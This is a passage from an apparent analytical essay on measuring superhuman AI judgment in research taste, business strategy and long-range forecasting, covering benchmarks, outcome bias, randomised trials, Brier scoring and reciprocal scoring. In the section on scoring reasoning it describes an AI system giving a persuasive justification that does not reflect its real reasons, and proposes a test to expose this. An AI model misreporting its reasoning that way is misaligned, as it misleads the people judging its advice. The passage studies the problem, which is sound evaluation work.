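|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers' preferences | No | 60% | 77% | 50% |
| Tier of management journal | Yes | 59.2% | 41.6% | 25% |
| Winner on benchmarks (45 pairs) | Yes | 64.4% | 48.9% | 50% |

The models beat the experts only where they had trained on thousands of earlier labels of the same kind. That ability is useful, but it is different from good judgment in a field with no such history. A benchmark comparison also starts from a fixed goal and two ideas that somebody already thought worth testing, so a system could win every comparison without being able to tell which goals matter.

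### Whether, when and which question

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested how well models predict whether and when research pays off. Their benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 was right 79.2 percent of the time when choosing which of four approaches would solve a problem, but 49.1 percent of the time when predicting whether an advance would happen by a certain date. Answering "no" to all of those date questions would have scored 57 percent. The dates GPT-5.4 predicted were on average 9.5 months too late.

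These results may make the models look worse than they are, because a scientist can judge that a line of research is promising without being able to guess the details of one result. Wu and colleagues created questions with the answer "no" by altering the details of real findings. GPT-5.4 got both versions of one question wrong. The original asked whether a method would strengthen the painkilling effect of opioids in mice without increasing side effects, and the altered version described the method as not strengthening the effect.

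The test of predicted dates is also skewed, because every advance in the set had happened by March 2026. A forecaster in 2024 who correctly believed that a certain kind of advance takes one to ten years would seem too pessimistic, because the set would include only the early arrivals. A fair test would also include predictions about advances that have not yet happened.

SnyderBench separates choosing a question from designing a study to answer it. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former advisor. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach people more about something important.

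GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's 9 percent of the time. From January 2026 onwards, almost all leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic won more often than they lost. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 had the best design result, 93 percent, according to a Chinese news report, 杨's *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (2026). On the importance of the question, only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was clearly ahead of Snyder, and no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons.

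The result for designs is impressive, though some of Snyder's papers are decades old and the models could draw on methods developed since. The result for questions is harder to interpret. Hall and Myers report that the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. They wonder whether the quality of a question in political science is a meaningful target at all, or whether people value a question because a person chose it. Yet if every grader had chosen at random, each model would have won about half the time. Most did worse, so at least some graders, perhaps the AI ones, must have shared a preference. We don't know whether they preferred important questions or only familiar ones.

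### Ratings before and after the work

TASTE, SnyderBench and the blinded review in IdeaTaste ask people to rate research that nobody has carried out. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) shows how misleading such ratings can be. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

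| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas had led on every measure but ended up behind on all of them. With only 43 projects, their final deficit could be due to chance, but their much larger fall in scores is statistically significant. In most cases, scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated. Among the AI ideas, those that had most excited reviewers tended to excite them less once the work was done.

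Reviewers' comments explain part of the fall. Before an idea was carried out, they often assumed that the method would succeed and asked how interesting that would be. Afterwards they could see the results, which comparisons were missing and how much computation the method needed. One reviewer had been impressed by an AI idea's plan to recruit native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped a planned human study from six AI ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas from the analysis did not change the conclusion.

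The ideas came from a 2024 model and covered only ways of prompting language models, so the gap may be smaller today. Si and colleagues also relied on reviewers to judge the final quality. Still, the study gives a good reason to distrust any claim of superhuman research taste that rests on how proposals read. More hopefully, a system trained by Wen, Si and colleagues predicted the outcomes of these unpublished projects with 63.6 percent accuracy, so the written ideas did contain some information about which would work.

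### An experiment that would settle the matter

A direct test of choosing research directions could be modelled on Si and colleagues' study. An AI system and a panel of leading researchers would each pick directions for the same field, with the same budget. An editor would put the descriptions into a common style, and the organisers would assign them at random to research teams that did not know who had picked them. The organisers would also have to fund some directions that both had rejected, to find out whether the rejections were right.

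Evaluators would need to choose the measures of success in advance, such as whether the main result held up when another laboratory repeated it after two years, and whether other groups were relying on it after ten. Experts could still disagree about which successes mattered most, but they would be arguing about results rather than proposals.

The test would have to be large. If 20 percent of the researchers' directions succeeded and 30 percent of the AI system's did, detecting the difference at the usual statistical standards would take about 290 projects for each. If each project took 100 hours, the test would require roughly 30 person-years of work, which an AI company could easily pay for. If each project instead occupied four people for five years, the test would require 11,600 person-years.

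Automation can make it easier to test many ideas in AI research. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that implements hundreds of model-generated ideas in parallel and reports how well they worked. Such a system could complete enough projects for a fair comparison, but only for ideas that a computer can test quickly.

For slower directions, a developer could train a model only on text written before 2005, ask it which directions looked best, and compare its choices with the next twenty years of results. Nobody would have to wait, and some work that was ignored at first would have had time to gain recognition. But the model would have much less training text than current models do, and if it chose a direction that nobody had pursued since 2005, there would be no results to compare with its choice.

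## Strategic advice judged by a single outcome

A research funder can pay a second team to follow a direction it turned down, but a company deciding whether to enter a market or buy a rival normally chooses once and sees one result.

### What goes into one result

Suppose an AI system advises a furniture maker to open shops in Poland, and three years later the shops are losing money. The advice may have been bad, but it's also possible that the Polish economy slumped, the company put the shops in the wrong streets, or a local rival cut its prices to drive the newcomer out. The company might even have lost more if it had not expanded into Poland, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

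Rivals make strategic advice particularly hard to judge because they respond to a strategy that works. Weis Markets, an American grocery chain, began selling cheap own-label products decades before its competitors. As Raynor and Ahmed (2013) recount in *Three Rules for Making a Company Truly Great*, Weis spent 28 consecutive years among the top 10 percent of American companies by return on assets, which is income divided by the book value of what a company owns. Then other grocers copied the idea and discount retailers started selling food. From 1996 onwards, Weis was never in the top 10 percent. A verdict on its strategy would depend heavily on the year of the assessment.

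A single result should change a judge's opinion of an adviser very little. Suppose that 50 percent of an ordinary adviser's decisions turn out well, that 55 percent of a good adviser's do, and that a given adviser is equally likely to be either. After one success, the probability that the adviser is good is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.50), or 52 percent. After one failure instead, it is 47 percent. Ten successes in a row would raise it only to 72 percent, and about one in a thousand ordinary advisers would have such a record by luck.

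An advantage of 5 percentage points may sound too small to matter, but it can reflect a lot of skill. If the better of two options succeeds 60 percent of the time and the worse one 40 percent, an adviser who picks the better option three times out of four has a success rate of

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

Tossing a coin would achieve 50 percent, and an adviser who never chose wrongly would achieve only 60 percent.

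### How long a track record takes

If decisions succeed at a known rate *p*₀ without the advice and at *p*₁ with it, the number of independent decisions needed under the usual statistical conventions is about

*n* = [(1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With *p*₀ at 0.50 and *p*₁ at 0.55, the formula gives the earlier figure of about 780. The difference between *p*₀ and *p*₁ is squared in the denominator, so doubling it to 10 points cuts *n* to about a quarter.

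Companies rarely know how often their decisions would have succeeded without the advice, so someone has to measure that rate in a second group of decisions made without it, which adds more random variation to the comparison. The table assumes five major decisions a year in each group.

| Success rate with advice | Decisions needed, known 50% baseline | Years | Decisions needed in each group, measured baseline | Years |
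|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 156 | 1,565 | 313 |
| 60% | 194 | 39 | 388 | 78 |
| 75% | 29 | 6 | 58 | 12 |

The last row shows how much luck increases the number of decisions needed. If observers could see directly which option was better, the adviser in the example above would be right 75 percent of the time, and 29 decisions would be enough. They need 780 because they see only whether each decision turned out well.

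Even these numbers are optimistic, because the results of decisions in the same company are not independent. A recession can make all five of a year's decisions fail. If results within a year have a correlation of 0.2, the number of decisions needed rises from 780 to about 1,400, which would take 280 years.

An AI adviser can build a record much faster than a person, because copies of it can advise many companies at once. A thousand companies could make the 3,130 decisions for the two-group comparison within eight months, though the results would take longer to arrive. This would suit decisions that many companies face, such as how to price a product, but few companies are deciding at any one time whether to merge with their largest rival. A claim of superhuman ability would also require the second group to get its advice from the best human strategists, who cannot be copied.

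### Judging by the result anyway

People draw much stronger conclusions from a single result than these calculations support. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They already knew the risk, so the death gave them no new information about whether the decision was sensible.

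Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no, but their ratings still depended on the outcome. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of the case. The effect was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, perhaps because participants had no earlier rating to remember and repeat.

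The bias persists even when people learn how the rejected option would have turned out. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won. The rejected option's result is also a single outcome affected by luck.

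Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can sometimes help people judge a decision. If the decision maker knew things that the judge doesn't, a bad outcome is some evidence that the decision maker knew the risk was high. Outcomes can also improve estimates of the odds when similar decisions recur. An AI system with superhuman strategic ability would often know or understand things that its judges did not, so its results would be legitimate evidence about its advice, but the judges would probably give each result far too much weight.

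### How much of a company's record is luck

Even a company's results over decades, which combine thousands of decisions, can be a misleading guide to the quality of its strategy. *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) compared the records of American companies from 1965 to 2008 with a model of pure chance. In the model, a company's rank next year depends only on its rank this year and on luck, with the same odds for every company. More companies stayed near the top than the model predicts, so luck cannot explain all the differences between them. But the model also produced enough long winning streaks that many observers could mistake luck for skill.

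Raynor and Ahmed used this approach to set a standard for more than 25,000 companies. To make luck an unlikely explanation, a company with ten years of data had to be in the top 10 percent for return on assets in all ten. A company with 45 years of data needed 16 such years. If each year were independent, the chance of reaching 16 by luck would be about four in a million. The standard has to be so high because, even in the chance model, good years tend to follow good years. Only 174 companies met it, and another 170 met a similar standard for staying in the top 20 to 40 percent.

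Of the companies praised in 19 well-known studies of business success, barely 12 percent met even the lower standard. The rest may have had excellent managers, but their results do not show it. *Sustained competitive advantage* (Wiggins and Ruefli, 2002) likewise found that very few of 6,772 companies performed exceptionally well, and very rarely for long.

Knowing that a company was probably not just lucky still doesn't show which of its decisions were good. Raynor and Ahmed compared an exceptional, a good and an average company in each of nine industries. Innovation, risk taking and attention to customers were about equally common in all three. Raynor and Ahmed eventually settled on two rules, to compete on something other than price and to put raising revenue ahead of cutting costs. But they found these rules by searching 27 companies for a pattern, and they don't know whether the executives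 followed the rules consciously. The rules still need to be tested on other companies.

Researchers have also found it hard to separate chief executives' influence from luck. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) describes a 2014 study in which Markus Fitza attributed 17.7 percent of the variation in companies' return on assets to their CEOs. When Fitza replaced all the real results with random numbers and repeated the analysis, the CEOs still seemed to explain 13.3 percent of the variation.

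This happens because most CEOs serve for only a few years, and averages of a few random numbers differ from one another. Quigley and Graffin's own data contained 20,348 annual results from 1,399 companies with 3,627 CEOs. With random results, the expected CEO effect is about

(3,627 − 1,399)/20,348 = 10.9%,

and their simulations gave 11.0 percent. They argue that better methods remove this false effect. Their preferred method gives a CEO effect of about 22 percent for the real data and 0.1 percent for random numbers.

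Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about luck, no method can clearly distinguish the CEO effect from chance. In *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023) reject both this conclusion and the largest recent estimates of the effect. They argue that a sound estimate must allow for good or bad performance that carries over from one year to the next.

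In Quigley and Graffin's figures, after accounting for the year, industry and company, the differences between CEOs have a variance of 13.7 and the remaining noise has a variance of 32.0. In a single year, the CEO would account for 13.7/(13.7 + 32.0), or 30 percent, of the combined variance. In a five-year average, the noise variance falls to 32.0/5 and the CEO's share rises to 68 percent, so a company's board could learn quite a lot from five years of results. But this assumes that luck in one year is independent of luck in the next. If one lucky contract improves profits for five years, that improvement is counted as the CEO's effect.

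A stricter test is whether information about a CEO improves a model's predictions of results left out of its training data. According to *Contextualized CEO Effect*, recent studies of this kind have found a negligible effect. A model could predict 3.54 percentage points more of the variation in results when text about CEOs' careers and their companies' circumstances was added.

### Randomising the advice

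A randomised trial avoids many of these problems, because luck and rivals should affect companies with and without the advice in much the same way. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small businesses in Kenya, such as fast-food joints and poultry farms. One group of owners got an assistant based on GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. Any kind of help might prompt owners to think harder about their business, so the control group received business guides, which earlier research suggested they would hardly use.

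Otis and colleagues surveyed the owners three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began, and 97 percent completed all four later surveys. Because small businesses' profits vary so much, the researchers combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index and adjusted for each business's earlier performance.

The trial showed no clear average effect. In one version of the analysis, the estimate was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. With an interval that wide, the trial could reliably detect only an average effect of about 0.16 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take about 6,300 businesses.

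The average hid a difference between weaker and stronger businesses that the researchers had planned in advance to look for. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, businesses that had been doing poorly did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15 percent. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. The weaker businesses were especially likely to follow generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise. The stronger ones found more specific improvements, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new car-wash detergent.

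The trial therefore measured the combined skill of the assistant and the owner. An AI system could think of better options than any human consultant and still harm clients who chose badly among them. A developer could reduce this problem by having the system recommend a single action, but the outcome would still depend on how well the client carried it out.

This is the strongest kind of evidence available about business advice, but the businesses were far from making long-range strategic decisions. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year, and the trial followed them for only two months. The trial also compared the advice with a little-used guide. A test for superhuman ability would need a third group advised by leading human consultants.

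*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), a more recent randomised study, measured something further from business results. It reports that 36 students who practised with an AI tool called Vantage scored 67.6 percent on their business plans, compared with 60.5 percent for 16 students who did not. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). The study tested what students learned from practice, and the scores were for written plans that nobody had yet tried. Si and colleagues' experiment with research ideas showed how much such ratings can change once someone carries out the ideas.

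### Simulated businesses and war games

Designers of a simulation can run the same company through the same period twice, once with an adviser's plan and once with a rival plan. They can give both runs the same recessions, machine breakdowns and changes in taste, so that luck largely cancels out. Suppose the better plan raises profit by a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting this takes about 1,570 runs of each plan if luck varies independently between runs, but only about 157 pairs of runs if shared luck gives the paired results a correlation of 0.9. A computer might finish those pairs in an afternoon, even if each run covers ten years.

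Reed's objection to practice in simulations applies here, because the designers can include only what they already know about customers. Suppose simulated customers never learn to wait for a sale. An adviser could then win by recommending constant discounts, which would fail with real shoppers. The simulation might also score a brilliant plan as a mistake because the plan depends on a fact about customers that the designers didn't know. That error would be harder to notice.

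Developers could test a simulation on businesses that produce quick results. They might simulate several hundred small shops, predict which advice will help each one, and check the predictions with a randomised trial. Accurate predictions would justify some trust in the simulation for similar shops over similar periods. They would justify much less trust in it for a ten-year plan at an aircraft manufacturer, where there are few past cases to check the simulation against.

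War games add opponents who can think. In some, fixed rules determine the result of each move, while in others experienced umpires decide what would plausibly happen. Umpires can handle moves the rules don't cover, but the result then depends on their opinion. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, the commander of the opposing side sank 16 warships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and carried on. They had reason to continue, since thousands of people were there to train, but the final result no longer tested the two sides' strategies.

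Games between people also take a lot of work to repeat. In a balanced game where players swap sides, showing that an AI system beats leading human strategists 60 percent of the time takes about 194 games. If each game lasts three days and needs 20 people, that is more than 11,600 days of work, or about 50 years for one person. The players would also learn from one game to the next, so the later games would not be independent of the earlier ones.

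AI systems could play all the roles thousands of times instead. That would show which strategy works best against those systems, but human governments or companies might respond differently. Unlike the Kenyan trial, war games include an opponent who tries to make the plan fail, as long-range strategy does. But they compress years into days, and the players don't face the consequences of losing a real war.

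### Scoring the reasoning

If results contain so little information, a judge might instead score the reasoning behind the advice. A memo recommending the shops in Poland could include predictions that rents will stay below a certain level, that half of first-time customers will return within a year, and that the largest rival will not cut its prices. Five memos a year with 20 such predictions each would give the judge 100 results a year instead of five. The judge could also check the memo's arithmetic and sources, and whether it discusses other options.

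Some of the most important predictions would never be tested, such as how a price war would go if the company stays out of it. An adviser could also predict many small facts correctly but misunderstand the one that decides whether the plan works. The judge would have to know which predictions matter most, which is a large part of strategic skill.

A bigger difficulty is that the judge needs to know what probabilities a good adviser would have given. Baron and Hershey could call a change in ratings a bias because they had told participants the exact odds. Strategists don't have exact odds. Suppose the shops will earn $300 million if they succeed and lose $100 million if they fail, so they are worth opening if the chance of success is above 25 percent. The AI system puts that chance at 35 percent, for an expected gain of $40 million. The judge puts it at 20 percent, for an expected loss of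 $20 million, and marks the advice as a mistake.

Opening the shops would not settle the disagreement. Even if the AI system's estimate of a 35 percent chance of success is exactly right, the shops will fail 65 percent of the time, and the judge, who estimated 20 percent, will then feel vindicated. It would take about 60 comparable ventures to show that the true rate was 35 percent and not 20. Without such a record, a judge who scores the system's reasoning is comparing its conclusions with their own, and will penalise it wherever it is right and they are wrong.

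Scoring the reasoning also assumes that the memo gives the real reasons for the advice. An AI system may write a persuasive justification that doesn't reflect how it reached its recommendation. A judge could test this by changing a supposedly decisive fact, such as the expected rent, and asking for new advice. If the recommendation stays the same when the rent triples, the rent was probably not the reason for it. This test can expose a false explanation before the outcome is known, but it cannot show that the real reasons are good.

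## Forecasts that take years to resolve

The dispute over the Polish shops was about whether the chance of success was 35 percent or 20 percent, and the outcome of one venture could not settle it. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking for probabilities on many precisely worded questions that eventually have clear answers, so forecasts can be judged by what happens rather than by anyone's opinion. But forecasts about 2036 can't be checked this way until 2036.

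### Rewarding honest probabilities

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *f*, the score is

(*f* − *x*)²,

where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Saying 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while saying 50 percent always scores 0.25.

Suppose the forecaster believes the chance is *p*. The score to expect is then

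*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when *f* equals *p*. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Some formulas that look reasonable lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between *f* and *x*, someone who believed an event was 80 percent likely would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying so, but only 0.20 for saying 100 percent.

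The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes overconfidence much more heavily, since a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

A score alone doesn't show how skilled a forecaster is, because some questions are easier than others. Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.16 on events with an 80 percent chance, whereas anyone can score almost 0 by predicting that the sun will rise. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, concludes that people can only rank forecasters against one another. Supporting a claim of superhuman forecasting therefore requires the best human forecasters to answer the same questions as the AI system.

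### Five hundred questions

On events whose true chance is 80 percent, a forecaster who says 80 percent averages 0.16 and one who says 70 percent averages 0.17. The better forecaster gains 0.05 on the other whenever the event happens and loses 0.15 whenever it doesn't. The average gain is only 0.01, but its standard deviation from question to question is 0.08. Detecting the difference under the usual statistical conventions takes

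[(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.08 / 0.01]² ≈ 500

independent questions. A forecaster who always said 50 percent would be much easier to tell apart from the better one, in about 56 questions.

Related questions each provide less information than independent ones. If the questions came in groups of ten, such as ten about each country's economy, and outcomes within a group had a correlation of 0.1, the number needed would rise from 500 to about 950.

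This problem is worse for ten-year questions, because everything people ask in 2026 about 2036 depends on the same ten years of history. A major war or financial crisis could change many of the answers at once. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of even 0.01, no number of questions could detect a 0.01 difference to the same standard, because the shared luck would never average out. Forecasters would have to repeat the exercise from other starting dates, which could take decades.

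### Where AI stands on short questions

The forecasting website Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest for people and AI forecasting systems (bots). On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer 2026 season, including first (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). When the season ended in September, bots took the top two places, the first time a bot had won the contest (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

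De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best people. He now thinks the models are close, but compares results like these to exhibition matches. A season has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins.

Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

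A statistical tie doesn't show that the two teams are equally good. Wilson's figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from a lead of about 6 points for the bots to a lead of about 6.5 points for the professionals. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the best systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first time a named AI system had done so. The institute considers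 the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and AI systems have since answered different questions, so comparing the two depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its most important objection for long-range forecasting is that AI systems may be copying prediction-market prices. When GPT-4.5, an earlier model, received the market prices for its questions, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A model can score well by copying a good market, but few markets offer a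 reliable price for events in 2050.

### From months to decades

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI systems equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and asks how quickly this success fades on other kinds. It may carry over only partly to questions about the distant future. Finding the latest news helps with questions that resolve soon. De Neufville describes an AI system that read Amharic election results for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. Such news is of little use for forecasting the 2040s. But AI systems can also work out much faster than people how often similar events happened in the past, which should help with forecasts at any range.

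Research forecasts give some reason for caution, since GPT-5.4 was far better at choosing which approach would solve a scientific problem than at predicting when it would do so. Skill may also fail to transfer between subjects. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had. Conversely, Nardo (2026) writes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* was mostly right about AI technology but mostly wrong about politics and culture. Nardo expects politics to have more influence on the future of AI, so a good record on the technology may be a poor guide to how well someone will forecast what comes next.

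Records of human forecasts over ten years or more would help to show how much forecasting skill remains at that range. Luke Muehlhauser looked for such records and concluded, in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, that past exercises teach us very little. Many forecasts were too vague to check, such as one from 1964 that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which left the phrase undefined. Others were precise but came without a probability. In 1972 someone predicted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the true figure was about 370. That error might be small if the forecast was a rough guess but serious if the forecaster was nearly certain.

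The exercises also rarely compared the forecasters with a simple rule, such as extending the current trend, so nobody can tell how hard the questions were. Often nobody planned to check the answers, so forecasters had little reason to try hard. Open Philanthropy also commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it expected the study to share several of these problems and advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

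The most encouraging evidence in the review covers only about a year. In the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament, superforecasters were roughly as accurate 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before. Ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at 375 days. If superforecasters' accuracy kept falling that slowly, they would still have some skill at ten years, but extending the trend that far is speculative.

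### Twenty-five years of world politics

A small study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues does cover decades. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions that 13 forecasters made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chances of border changes and a nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing topics to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

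The table gives average Brier scores. For nuclear war, the specialists are experts on the spread of nuclear weapons. The last row shows how they would have scored if history had gone differently.

| Topic | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Nuclear war, as history went | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear war, had one begun between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

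Specialists on nuclear weapons beat both the other forecasters and a rule that gave every country the average rate of change for the period, even though the rule used rates that nobody could have known in advance. Specialists on borders had no such advantage, and errors on border questions grew 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast. Skill at long-range forecasting therefore seems possible in some subjects, but expertise doesn't guarantee it.

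The evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues stress. Only four of the forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 were specialists on nuclear weapons. They spent about a minute on each country and had to give probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points. Sixty-five percent of all answers were zero. The 25-year nuclear questions had five positive outcomes, but these came from only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The last two counted twice because they appeared in both years' questions.

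The last two rows of the table show how fragile such a record can be. The specialists scored better on nuclear war because they thought it less likely and it didn't happen. One war would have reversed the ranking. The specialists may have been right that war was very unlikely, or the world may have been lucky, and a single run of history isn't enough to tell which.

### Predicting the other forecasters

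*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method of scoring forecasts that needs no outcome. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and ask each one to predict another group's median forecast. Those who come closest get the best scores. A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and unbiased should conclude that the best guess about its median is also the best guess about the truth.

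Reciprocal scoring can fail if forecasters expect little effort from one another. If everyone expects the others to write down 0 without thinking, then writing 0 earns the best score. Karger and colleagues therefore want forecasters with strong records, at least some of whom the others can trust to make an effort.

In June 2021, researchers tested reciprocal scoring on questions that resolved within a month, about topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first group could win money for accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. The second, the reciprocal scoring group, could win money for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third group's prizes had nothing to do with accuracy. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were clearly better than the third.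 On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal scoring group.

Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters to predict each other's estimates of American COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies. Nobody could have scored these forecasts against later events, because the country could go through the pandemic only once.

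The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder, but it only tested forecasts a few weeks ahead. On a ten-year question, a whole panel may share a mistaken view, in which case reciprocal scoring penalises anyone who sees the mistake.

Suppose an AI system correctly estimates a 60 percent chance that an event will happen by 2036 and expects the panel's median to be 20 percent. If the penalty is the squared distance from the median, the system expects a penalty of (0.60 − 0.20)² = 0.16 for reporting 60 percent and none for reporting 20 percent. Under the Brier score, its expected penalty would be 0.24 for reporting 60 percent and 0.40 for reporting 20 percent. Scoring against the median therefore favors reporting 20 percent by 0.16, the same margin by which the Brier score favors reporting the correct 60 percent.

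Karger and colleagues recognise that this problem arises when one forecaster has read something the others have missed, such as an untranslated article. They propose using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. This works for information that other people can find and understand. A larger team doesn't help if the AI system's advantage is an inference that no human forecaster would make.

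Organisers could replace the human panel with other leading AI systems. A forecast would then no longer have to match what people would predict to get the best score, but the scoring would reward any mistake a system shared with the panel. Systems trained on much the same text probably share many mistakes.

### Evidence before 2036

The most direct early evidence of superhuman long-range forecasting would be a lead over the best human forecasters that held up on questions about more distant events. A tournament could ask both sides hundreds of new questions every year about events three months, one year and three years away. If the AI system's lead were about as large at three years as at three months, it would be reasonable to expect some lead at ten years. If the lead had almost disappeared by three years, the system's short-range record would be weak evidence of its skill at ten. The questions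 would have to cover many subjects, because the specialists on weapons and borders performed so differently.

Developers could get results sooner by training models only on text from before a certain date, as in the test of research directions described earlier. This approach suits long-range forecasting better than it suits research directions, because a question such as whether a border will change has an answer whichever research people pursue. A model trained on text from before 1997 could answer the questions that Tetlock put to his 34 forecasters. Using other cutoff dates would add different stretches of history and reduce the problem of shared luck. But developers would have to make sure the training data contained no later text, and human forecasts from the time are scarce. Success would also be evidence only of what that model could do, and a current model trained on far more text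 might behave differently.

Another test would be whether an AI system can predict how experts will change their minds. If a panel uses its information well and gives an event a 20 percent chance today, its forecast in two years should also be 20 percent on average, because a panel that expected to raise or lower its forecast should already have done so. Suppose the AI system disagrees with the panel on several hundred ten-year questions, and over the next two years the panel's forecasts keep moving towards the system's. Organisers would then know that the system had found something the experts had missed, eight years before the questions resolved.

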